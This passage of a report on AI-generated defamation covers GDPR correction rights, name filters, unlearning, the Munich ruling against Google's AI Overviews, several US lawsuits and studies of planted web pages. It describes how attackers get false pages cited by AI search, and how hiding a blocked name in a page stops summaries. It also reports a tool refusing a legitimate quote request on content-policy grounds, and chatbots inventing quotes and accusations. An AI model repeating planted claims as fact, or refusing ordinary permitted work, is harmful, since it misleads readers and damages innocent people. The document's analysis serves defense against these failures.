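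noyb takes the strictest position. It argues that the GDPR covers data inside a company's systems just as much as data that the company shows to users, so hiding a falsehood does not correct it.

The disagreement is about what it means to store something. If a model reliably prints a woman's home address when somebody types her name, it seems artificial to deny that the model contains the address in some form. The board's approach handles that example better than Hamburg's does. Holmen's case is different, because presumably no training document described him as a murderer, and the story may not have existed until the model generated it. The board's test concerns data used in training, so at most it would cover his name, his town and perhaps his sons.

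The story could later have become training data through Holmen's own conversation with ChatGPT, which contains his name and the full accusation. noyb points out that ChatGPT by default feeds users' conversations back into training.

The dispute over weights therefore matters more to people whose real data a model has memorized than to people it has invented things about. Even if noyb wins the argument, nobody can identify the part of the model that contains the false claim that Holmen committed murder.

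### What a provider can change

A **prompt block** acts on the question. When the system detects a certain name in the user's message, it declines to answer or withholds a particular detail. Answers to questions that don't match the block stay the same, so a question about "the Trondheim father in the pond case" might get past a block on Holmen's name. The broader the block, the more true information it withholds along with the falsehood.

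An **output filter on a name** acts on the answer, whatever the question was. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, then stop at the name with an error message. Users soon found other blocked names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal in a bribery case he had helped to expose, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and restored the name within days.

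The filter blocked the name David Mayer no matter which David Mayer was meant, and many people have that name. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. A job applicant named Brian Hood could not have used it to polish his résumé without removing his name. Anyone could also stop ChatGPT from summarizing a web page by hiding a blocked name in it. The filter did not apply to OpenAI's service for developers, so people using the same models there could still get the false claims.

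Blocking one detail about one person, as OpenAI can now do for public figures, is clearly better than this. But the system still has to work out which person an answer is about. That is easier for a senator than for Ilse Varnholt, if someone else with her name did lose her job over fraud.

With an **override by live search**, the model reads current web pages about the person and relies on them over its own memory. This apparently ended the murder story, and the Canadian regulators report that OpenAI now uses it to process correction requests. It needs no change to the weights and leaves accurate information available. But when search is off or finds nothing, the model answers as it did before. The method also requires a truthful page about the person. If nothing online explains why Varnholt left the shipping firm, OpenAI has nothing to point the model to, unless she publishes a page denying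 an accusation that few people have heard.

**Model editing and unlearning** change a model's weights. An edit replaces one learned association with another, such as a wrong birth date with the right one. Unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain text. They come closest to what noyb asked for, but both have performed poorly in realistic tests.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods that had scored 96.8% in earlier work succeeded only 38.5% of the time in a more realistic setup. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, which made it much easier to get the next word right. The methods failed drastically when the researchers made a thousand edits to the same model, one after another. A provider with many millions of users could receive a thousand correction requests quickly.

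Unlearned material can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of methods designed to remove information while keeping the model useful. After unlearning, the models retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine step to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it. Better methods may exist by now, but a regulator would be wise to test the model in the form the public uses.

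Neither technique suits an invented claim very well. A wrong birth date can be replaced with the right one. But if an edit removes the murder claim about Holmen, the model still lacks the information to answer questions about him and might invent another crime, such as embezzlement. Training the model to say that it has no information about him would make more sense, because this targets its tendency to guess.

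**Retraining** produces new weights from data that excludes the person. noyb considers it the only way to be absolutely sure that the output is gone, given current knowledge of AI. Retraining for each complaint would be far too expensive, but providers regularly train new models anyway. OpenAI has retired the early versions of ChatGPT that the Canadian investigation covered, and it now uses a filter to detect and mask names and phone numbers in training text. Data can therefore leave a company's models within a generation or two, as long as the filter detects it.

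However, retraining can't guarantee the result noyb expects. It removes what a model learned about Holmen, but the model probably never learned the false murder claim from its training data. A model trained without his name may decline to answer, which would be an improvement, but it may also guess.

For a private person, the most practical safeguard today is probably to combine live search with training the model to decline when the search finds nothing. These are suppression and abstention, and neither corrects the model in the sense noyb means.

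### Proposals to change the regulation

The EU may soon write suppression into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on October 21, 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Parliament should settle its position in February, and the three institutions will then negotiate.

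The Council's text would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, though people would have a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) condemns this as a "digital expropriation" and notes that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply. The change would make it harder for a person to have data erased by claiming that the training was unlawful. Holmen's main argument would still hold, because it rests on the data being inaccurate. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council also dropped the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

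The part closest to the argument over weights concerns sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set by accident. Under the Council's rule, as Cornelißen (2026) summarizes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, a company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's version, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it, would have allowed this fallback whenever deletion took disproportionate effort, a much easier condition to meet.

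Either version would accept that some data will stay in a model and that hiding it can be enough, which noyb rejects. The rule would not apply directly to Holmen's case, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article and the proposal covers real data that was unintentionally included in training. Still, once the law accepts suppression for somebody's medical history, it will be difficult to insist that a company change a model's weights to correct a false birthday.

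### When the author is a person or an agent

All these remedies work only if the falsehood comes from the model and a known company runs it. If Varnholt's former business partner has a chatbot write fake reviews accusing her of fraud, the reviews will stay online even if OpenAI or any other provider corrects all of its model's information about her.

She can make legal demands of the partner himself. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2003 that publishing information about people on the open internet is not purely personal. He is therefore a controller, with the same duty of accuracy as OpenAI. A company whose sales agent attacked her would also be a controller, and she could require it to correct both the post and the agent's memory files, so that the agent does not repeat the claim.

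An anonymous operator has all of these obligations to her, but she cannot ask for them to be met because she has nobody to write to. The model's provider may know who holds the account, but her right of access covers data about her and does not generally entitle her to a customer's name. She would probably need a court order to get it. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there may be no account.

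A name filter at the provider would stop its models from writing about Ilse Varnholt, but also about everyone else with her name. Closing the operator's account would be more precise. Neither measure would work once the operator switched to another provider's model.

The Court of Justice held in 2022 that a search engine must remove a result when the person it concerns shows that the information is manifestly inaccurate. The person need not first win a case against the author. The court went further in December 2025, in a case about an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The website removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court ruled that an online marketplace of this kind is a controller for the personal data in its advertisements, and must check before publication whether an advertisement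 with sensitive data comes from the person it describes. That rule would not obviously cover an accusation of fraud in a review.

Varnholt can send these requests without knowing who attacked her, but she needs one for every site and every copy. If the pages she misses are the only ones that mention her, a chatbot will find them through live search, the same mechanism that corrected ChatGPT's answers about Holmen, and may repeat what they say.

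## Answers built on web pages: the Munich ruling against Google

Live search gives a model current documents, but the model can still write accusations that none of them contain. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results, made such accusations against two German publishing companies. On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making the accusations because it regarded the summaries as Google's own statements. American courts have put more weight on what a company knew about a falsehood, and people who sued over AI answers in the United States have had mixed results so far.

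### The wrong publisher

The first company is a Munich publishing house with twelve brands and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second belongs to the first and publishes books and magazines about technology and history. On January 20, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and listed the shop's allegedly dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid identification. It included advice not to pay and to find a lawyer. Six days later, another search produced a new text that included a further allegation that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

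When users typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam", and the overview then confirmed the suspicion.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about other businesses. The article did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with those businesses. The publishers denied any connection in a sworn statement, which Google did not substantially contest.

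The judgment does not explain how the error arose, but the similarity between two company names may have caused it. The second overview gave "Medienverlag24" as another name for Verlagshaus24, and both names combine a German word for a publisher with the number 24. Presumably the search found no page that accused Verlagshaus24 of this scam and returned the closest matches, which were about businesses with similar names. The model then answered from those pages, treated the two names as one business, and applied every accusation in the article to the wrong company.

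Abstention is a poor defense against this kind of error, because the model had plenty of information, all of it about somebody else.

Search summaries can also confuse two people. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft by Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator. A summary in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, introduced him correctly and then added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Another man, the convicted terrorist Jeffrey Battle, had received that prison term. A court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

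### Comparing each claim with its page

The Munich court pointed out that Google could have checked the overview against the pages behind it. Software could split the answer into separate claims, find the cited passage for each one, and check whether the passage supports the claim about this particular company or person. It would then remove any claim that failed. The claims about Verlagshaus24 are examples of what such a check would catch.

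| Claim in the overviews | What the pages contained | Likely result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is connected with certain other businesses | No linked page made this connection | Caught |
| It bills people after phone calls they do not remember | The law firm's article, which the claim evidently came from, concerned another business | Caught only if the software compares the names |
| It takes payment for digital content and does not unlock it | Some customers may have written this in reviews | Passed |

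The software has to establish whom each page is about before it compares anything else. If it has already accepted that Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24 are the same business, the claim about phone calls appears to have a good source.

Battle's case is harder because each part of the summary was true of one of the two men. A page about a man named Battle supported the prison sentence, and software could easily take "Jeffery" and "Jeffrey" for two spellings of one name. To tell the men apart, it would have to compare other details, such as their occupations and where they lived. When the pages don't contain enough detail to distinguish two people, the safest answer leaves out the accusation.

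A checker also makes mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the claims in overviews lack support, and that the checker catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of the supported claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it would remove 18 of the 20 unsupported ones and 49 of the 980 supported ones, so most of the claims it removed would be supported. This trade-off is bad for recipes or opening hours but good for claims that somebody committed a crime, because a reader who misses a true accusation in the summary can still find it through the links. It makes sense to apply the strictest check only to damaging claims about identifiable people and companies.

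The rate of unsupported claims is uncertain. Google says the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate but gives no number, and the judgment contains no error rate. The figures for legal research tools that Popchanovska and colleagues cite are a poor guide, because legal research is more demanding than most searches and those tests did not measure claims about people separately.

### Four months from complaint to order

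On February 2, 2026, the publishers' lawyers demanded by letter and email that Google stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it appeared again. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10, a search still produced an overview that made much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on February 24.

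Before the court ruled, searches began to produce overviews with a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious business that people mentioned in similar contexts. Google's system could therefore distinguish between the companies. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it is hard to know whether the complaint contributed to it.

Google argued that the case had become pointless because the old text no longer appeared. The court disagreed because overviews vary from one search to the next, Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same accusations again, and it had not signed the undertaking. The ruling therefore made Google bear that uncertainty instead of its victims. Arve Hjalmar Holmen faces the same uncertainty about whether ChatGPT's murder story is gone.

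The order bans eight claims about the first company and seven about the second, as they appeared in the two overviews. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The court refused to limit the order to Germany.

### Whose statement is an overview?

Google's main defense was that it runs a search engine, which automatically displays what others have written. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that search engines do not have to check pages before listing them and must act only when somebody alerts them to an obvious violation of the law. The court reasoned that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds.

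The Munich court distinguished overviews from lists of links because people can find their way around the internet without overviews, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The overview in this case had also answered the question in its own words, sorted the accusations under headings and added advice. Above all, it contained accusations that were missing from the linked pages. The court attributed these to Google because only Google controls the algorithms that produced them.

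Google also argued that users can see the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court compared such users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made a complete statement by itself, and it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Further explanations appeared only after a click on a three-dot symbol. The court added that if users had to open every link, overviews would be much less useful than Google claims.

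This reasoning is convincing about links but less conclusive about warnings, because the court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the text would have changed the outcome. A specific warning, such as "No linked page connects this company with the scam", would change what readers believe. A general notice that AI can make mistakes probably would not, since it appears on true and false answers alike.

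The court's last major reason was that if Google only had to remove obviously unlawful statements, nobody would be responsible for a false accusation that takes some effort to disprove. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it had never accused them of anything.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) presents the decision as making liability possible whenever a summary contains an invented claim. The judgment is slightly more cautious, because it leaves open whether Google must check an overview only after a complaint. Google had received a complaint in this case and still hadn't checked. Under such a rule, the complaint would not have to show an obvious violation, though it must for ordinary search results.

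### What Google got right

Google objected that the complaint did not explain why most of the claims were false, and that it could not know whether the companies were connected. Outsiders often can't verify business ties, and real fraudsters can send complaints too. The objection doesn't excuse the connection the overview invented, because Google only had to notice that its sources did not mention one. It is stronger for claims that had some basis on the web.

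Google showed the court reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for and never received, unjustified payment reminders, and changing names and web addresses. A fair summary of these complaints would have been useful to somebody about to order a magazine. But because the accusations could seriously damage a business, the court required Google to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

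The ruling oddly holds summaries to a stricter standard than their sources. A review site has to examine a review only after somebody reports it, so a shopper could still read a complaint there that Google may no longer state as fact. An overview might be legally safer if it attributed the complaints to customers, since the court objected partly to Google presenting them as its own statements, but the judgment does not settle this. If Google responded by leaving out every complaint it could not prove, overviews would stop warning people about some real scams.

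The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of speech, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. The opinion also rested on false facts. Security Management, a trade magazine, overstates the ruling when it reports that the court found no free-speech protection for AI statements.

The publishers lost on two points. The court did not consider the claim linking them with a debt collector damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The court also declined to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means, because it found that neither overview contained it. This appears to be a mistake, since the last sentence of the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, has almost exactly those words.

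### How far the ruling reaches

Because the plaintiffs are companies and the GDPR protects only living people, they relied on a company's right to its reputation under German civil law. Individuals have a similar right, and the court's arguments about authorship and the lack of another remedy would apply to Varnholt at least as well. But the court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, so her case might have to proceed under data protection law.

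The order is also only interim. In these faster proceedings, the publishers had to make their case credible without a full trial, and they did not receive damages. Google said in June that it would appeal, describing the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". Connor (2026) reported that month in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not yet final.

Other German courts have been moving in a similar direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a Hamburg decision that applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up, and decisions in Frankfurt and Hamm under competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may soon address the issue. Vetrugno sees the courts converging, but a ruling under competition law might not decide what a company owes a person it has defamed.

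### American lawsuits and the question of fault

A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement even if the company was not careless. In the United States, people who sue for defamation generally want money and have to show fault. Public figures must show "actual malice", a misleading term for knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Private people often have to show less. In Tennessee, for example, they need only show negligence.

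The first of the three cases involved a chatbot's answer rather than a search summary. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it generated the claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of this. He sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence.

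The Delaware judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, later summarized the Georgia court's reasons. The evidence showed that ChatGPT had displayed warnings, and the circumstances did not support the view that a reasonable reader would have believed the answer. Walters also argued that OpenAI was at fault because it promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinates. The court distinguished knowing that a product makes errors from knowing about a specific one, and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

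Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying to show that Google did know. He alleges that he first alerted it in December 2023, in a post on X about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google's legal department two more letters in the summer of 2025. His lawsuit covers 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made after the second letter, the earliest two days later. They include false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He alleges that the AI also made up sources for its claims. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

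On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's request to dismiss the case. This is a limited result, because at this stage a Delaware court takes the allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Adams did not know what Starbuck's letters contained. She declined to consider Google's warnings because she had no evidence of their wording or who had seen them, so their legal effect remains undecided in this case.

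Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI itself. He alleges that it admitted it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a bias that Google deliberately built in. Google replied that Starbuck can't claim the AI habitually fabricates and also treat its statements as reliable. Adams let both allegations stand because they were possible. The AI's statements look like very weak evidence, though, because a system that can invent a criminal record could also have invented these admissions, and a chatbot does not normally have access to usage records or its developers' motives.

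The letters could matter much more. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that continuing to publish the statements after Google's executives and lawyers knew they were false might be enough for actual malice. The relevant knowledge would be the company's, not the AI's. Google argued that a letter to its legal department does not prove that the people responsible for the AI's answers knew. Adams accepted that Starbuck will eventually have to prove that those people knew, but would not dismiss the case before Starbuck could gather evidence.

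James Keene's lawsuit is the closest American parallel to the Munich case because it concerns AI Overviews. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series "Black Bird" dramatizes his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 an overview said he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia article did not say this. A later answer allegedly added that he had murdered three women. In the series, Keene's character befriends a suspected serial killer in prison. The overview may have merged the two men because they often appear on the same pages, an error that can happen even when names are not similar.

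Keene says that he complained several times in May and June 2025, and that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error. According to his amended complaint of October 14, 2026, an overview again stated in June 2026 that he had a life sentence. Others described him as a drug and gun dealer in July and a former drug "kingpin" in September. That September, before he filed the amended complaint, a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, treating Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Google had argued that its overviews were starting points for research and carried a warning that AI "may include mistakes". The judge found that the parties disagreed about whether the warning had appeared.

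### What each ruling encourages companies to build

Liability does not fix a model, but it makes some fixes worth paying for. The rulings differ in which ones.

| Case | Outcome so far | Measure it encourages most |
|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | Interim order against Google | Comparing accusations with their sources |
| Walters | OpenAI won | Visible warnings |
| Starbuck and Keene | Both may continue | Acting on complaints and checking that the falsehood stays away |

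Warnings are the cheapest of these measures and probably the least effective. They do not reduce the number of false statements, and a recruiter who sees a false statement about Varnholt may still decide not to take the risk, despite the warning. Because Walters focuses on what a company knew, it also gives companies little reason to look for errors about particular people, since they are safer not knowing about them. A serious counterargument is that a company that had to pay damages for every falsehood nobody could have foreseen might make its models refuse to discuss people at all.

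After a complaint, a company can no longer say that it did not know about the falsehood. If Starbuck or Keene wins on this basis, companies will have good reason to route complaints to people who can change the system. Keene's allegations also suggest that removing one sentence is not enough. A company would need to ask the model the same question in several ways, repeat the test over time, and check every new model for the falsehood. This could also protect Varnholt, once she had found out and complained.

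The Munich approach is the only one of the three that gives Google a strong reason to check before anybody complains, although the court left open whether the duty starts that early. It also encourages the simpler measure of showing no overview when a search combines a name with an accusation. Google would then display ordinary links and regain the protection that search engines have. Users would lose a convenience but could still read the pages themselves. For private individuals, this is probably the best compromise, because it does not depend on the model telling two people apart.

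Checking an AI answer against its sources would not catch the fake reviews by Varnholt's former business partner, because the reviews would support every claim in an accurate summary of them.

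## False web pages that AI systems repeat as fact

An AI system that accurately summarizes a web page written to deceive still spreads the lie. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how little work it takes to mislead people this way.

### A championship that never took place

Germain published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It ranked him first, ahead of other reporters, in a South Dakota contest that never happened. Some of the reporters were real and had let him use their names, and he made up the rest. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site had little traffic, yet within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to anyone who asked.

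Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews copied the text of Germain's page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, perhaps only because it had not found the page yet. Some answers from the other chatbots said the ranking might be a joke. According to Futurism, Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, which seemed to stop those warnings. Someone publishing a false page to deceive people could add the same sentence.

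He also wrote a page about fictional traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for the subject, Google's overview named two of the officers and their cities.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the weakness and were working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named any journalist, and that ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, traced the story to one "misleading or humorous source". On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers, which PPC Land (2026) describes as an application of existing rules. Sites that break these policies can rank lower or disappear from results. It is hard to tell how much of this would help someone less visible, such as Ilse Varnholt, because the BBC had by then reported that the hot dog story was false, and nobody would do that for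 her.

### Why one page can be enough

Germain's test was a demonstration with harmless claims and cannot show how often planted pages succeed. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* for data voids, subjects that the web barely covers. They invented 56 claims, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

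Of the 504 answers, 31% used the planted page or linked to it. The invented material itself appeared in 149 answers, and only 40 of those expressed any doubt about it. So about 22% of all answers repeated an invention without a warning. The site that hosted the page made the most difference:

| Site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old, with links from other sites | 78% | 38% | 52% |
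| New, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, also found that AI search services are unlikely to cite false claims on a new publisher's own site. Even 40 posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citations within a week. Germain's site presumably did better because it was older and better connected. But an attacker can post on a public platform that AI systems already cite. When the researchers did this with a made-up concept, eight of ten AI search services cited their articles within seven days. They also paid $14 to a vendor that promotes clients in AI answers. The vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic, and one service cited a post within an hour.

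Planting false pages is harder when other pages cover the same subject. After first citing the planted articles, services cited them in 63% of later answers about the made-up concept, but in only 19% of later answers about a subject that people were already discussing online. The two subjects differed in other ways, so competition from other pages may not explain the whole gap. Still, a false page about Varnholt might not have to compete with any others, whereas one about a senator has to compete with thousands.

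Neither team planted accusations against real people, for good ethical reasons, and AI systems might repeat such accusations less often than they repeated the planted claims. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, questions that presupposed a conspiracy were the least likely to bring up the planted page, possibly because they triggered safeguards. A matter-of-fact sentence about why a bookkeeper left her job seems less likely to trigger any. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Guerra and colleagues tested.

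### How an attack returns as a neutral answer

Varnholt's former business partner could write and post his five fake reviews without any AI. A recruiter then asks a chatbot about Varnholt, and it answers that, according to former colleagues, the shipping firm dismissed her for fraud. If the partner had told the recruiter this himself, his grudge would have been a reason to doubt it. The chatbot's answer doesn't reveal the grudge and reads like the result of research.

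An AI system could repeat a post the sales agent wrote to discredit her in the same way, even though the system isn't trying to discredit her. It would have no reason to refuse at this point, because the recruiter's question is innocent and the summary accurately reports its source.

The answer may also omit any doubts stated on the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search often answer from the snippet, the few lines shown with a search result, without opening the page. If the snippet contains the accusation and "this is only a rumor" appears further down the page, the recruiter may get only the accusation.

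Someone who plants a false claim online can then use an AI answer that repeats it as apparent proof. In a criminal case in Oregon, the FBI alleges that a man posing as a San Francisco 49ers football player took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women with an accomplice (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents, search engines and AI occasionally confirmed his story because of his own social media posts. He also appears to have posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that called him a 49ers receiver. The screenshot looks like independent confirmation, although it goes back to his own posts. His false claim was a flattering one about himself, but the same method would work for an accusation.

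### Quotes that Scott Shambaugh never said

A respected news site can also publish a false page without intending to deceive. On February 13, 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an AI agent had publicly attacked. The article attributed several sentences to his blog that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

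Ars Technica pulled the article the same day. In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Ars Technica editor-in-chief Ken Fisher then admitted that the site had broken its own rules by attributing AI-generated quotations to someone who did not say them. He apologized to Shambaugh.

Shambaugh's site blocks AI scrapers, programs that collect web text for AI systems. On The Shamblog, he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes, and that it could not open the page and made up plausible ones. Benj Edwards, the reporter who took responsibility, gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. He said that, while working with a fever, he had tried to extract exact quotes with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool failed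 on content-policy grounds because the post mentioned harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and did not check it against the blog.

Edwards was defending himself, but he witnessed what happened, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. If it is right, the block on scrapers played no part in the error, because ChatGPT had the text. In that case a refusal did contribute, since the first tool refused a legitimate request and a tired reporter improvised. On either account, a simple program could have prevented the false quotes by searching the blog for each quoted sentence. That is much easier than checking whether a summary is fair, because a direct quotation only has to match the original text.

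### Ranking sources by reliability

The exact-match check would not stop the fake reviews of Varnholt, because a chatbot could quote them perfectly. Defenses against planted pages have to judge the source itself, so they can also hurt people who tell the truth. Suppose a nurse truthfully writes on her blog that a named surgeon operated while drunk, and nobody else has reported it. From the outside, her post looks much like one that falsely accuses Varnholt.

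One defense is to give more weight to more reputable sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple version for health questions. The system scores how closely each page matches the question, then multiplies the score by a fixed weight: 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user-generated content.

Suppose a fake review matches the recruiter's question at 0.9, and a newspaper item listing Varnholt as a speaker at a trade fair matches it at 0.4. The review scores 0.36 and the newspaper item 0.30, so the review still ranks first. Ranking helps when a better source covers the same question, but for most private people no such source exists. A minimum score of 0.5 would exclude the review, but it would also exclude the nurse's post, which would score 0.45 for an equally close match.

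Weighting sources by reputation can also rank a false page above an accurate one. If somebody asked what Shambaugh had said about the agent, these weights would put the article with the false quotes above his own blog, assuming both pages matched the question equally well.

Language models already favor information from institutions to some extent. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing and varied the source named for each. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favored it over the government's, even though the repetition added no new source. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but mostly not enough. Retraining one small model and instructing it to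 consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

The team does not recommend a universal ranking. It considers trust in institutions generally good, but notes that marginalized people can be more credible than an institution about how it treats them. The nurse might be in that position if the hospital's website praises the surgeon.

### Requiring a second source

A stricter rule would keep an accusation out of an answer until a second, independent source confirms it. This would have stopped a lie that existed on only one page, like Germain's. But it is hard to decide which sources count as independent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) proposes a vote weighted by each source's reliability, and notes that a "source" can be as small as a single social media account. If a system simply added up the weights from the health example, two fake accounts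 would outvote a newspaper by 0.80 to 0.75, and Varnholt's former partner has five.

The rule therefore has to count independent sources instead of pages. Five reviews that appear on one day with the same details should count as one source, along with any news story that only repeats them. But a patient attacker can vary the wording and the dates. Guerra and colleagues doubt that existing defenses would handle data voids, because planted pages look ordinary and there are few independent pages to compare them with.

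A better test is whether a source can be found outside its own website. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes checking a real company whose fictional website claimed more than 850 employees. Elliott's team found no trace elsewhere of the company's supposed chief executive or technology chief. The team's weeks of research in lawsuits, property records and corporate filings also contradicted the website's portrayal of a global business. An AI system could make some of these checks before repeating an accusation, though finding no trace of a private person with a common name proves little.

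This rule would harm the nurse more than any other rule. AI answers would leave out her warning until a journalist or the medical board took it up, and patients might need it before then. Many victims of abuse have no second witness. The rule should at least accept a single authoritative record, such as a court judgment, or it would also hide proven crimes. It should also apply only to the AI's own answer and leave the nurse's post in ordinary search results.

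### Saying who makes the claim

Attribution has the advantage of keeping true accusations available. The answer would say, "One blog post, by a nurse who says she worked with the surgeon, accuses him of operating while drunk. No other source was found." Germain argues that ordinary search provided some of this attribution automatically. Readers who saw Germain's ranking on his own website could suspect bias, whereas many readers of an AI answer never click the link.

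The attribution therefore has to be in the sentence itself. Current systems do not reliably provide such signals. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, 41% of the answers that repeated planted material expressed doubt when the user had asked skeptically, compared with 16% when the question was neutral. The recruiter, who has no reason to be suspicious, would probably ask neutrally.

Even an accurate attribution such as "Five anonymous reviews accuse her of fraud" may, like a warning, fail to save Varnholt's job offer. Attribution can also hurt the nurse if she wrote under a pseudonym and the answer includes enough detail for her employer to recognize her. A reasonable compromise is to attribute accusations to authors who can be held responsible for them, and to withhold anonymous accusations against private people until they are confirmed. This would still silence some honest whistleblowers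 who can't safely give their names.

### After a page comes down

If Varnholt gets the reviews removed, AI answers should stop repeating them, though it may take some time. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles from their main experiment after eleven days and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations fell, but the Chinese chatbot Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the made-up concept on each of those four days, probably because of stored copies and search indexes that had not yet updated.

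A provider could fix much of this by checking that a page still exists before using it in an answer about a person's conduct. The check would slow the answer slightly and would not catch copies on other sites. It would also give more power to anyone who can get a page removed. If the surgeon's lawyer frightened the blog's host into deleting the nurse's post, her accusation would vanish from AI answers too, without anyone having shown it to be false. So when a page is missing, the system should look for the reason. It should drop the claim if it finds a court order or a retraction, but only treat the claim with more caution if the deletion is unexplained.

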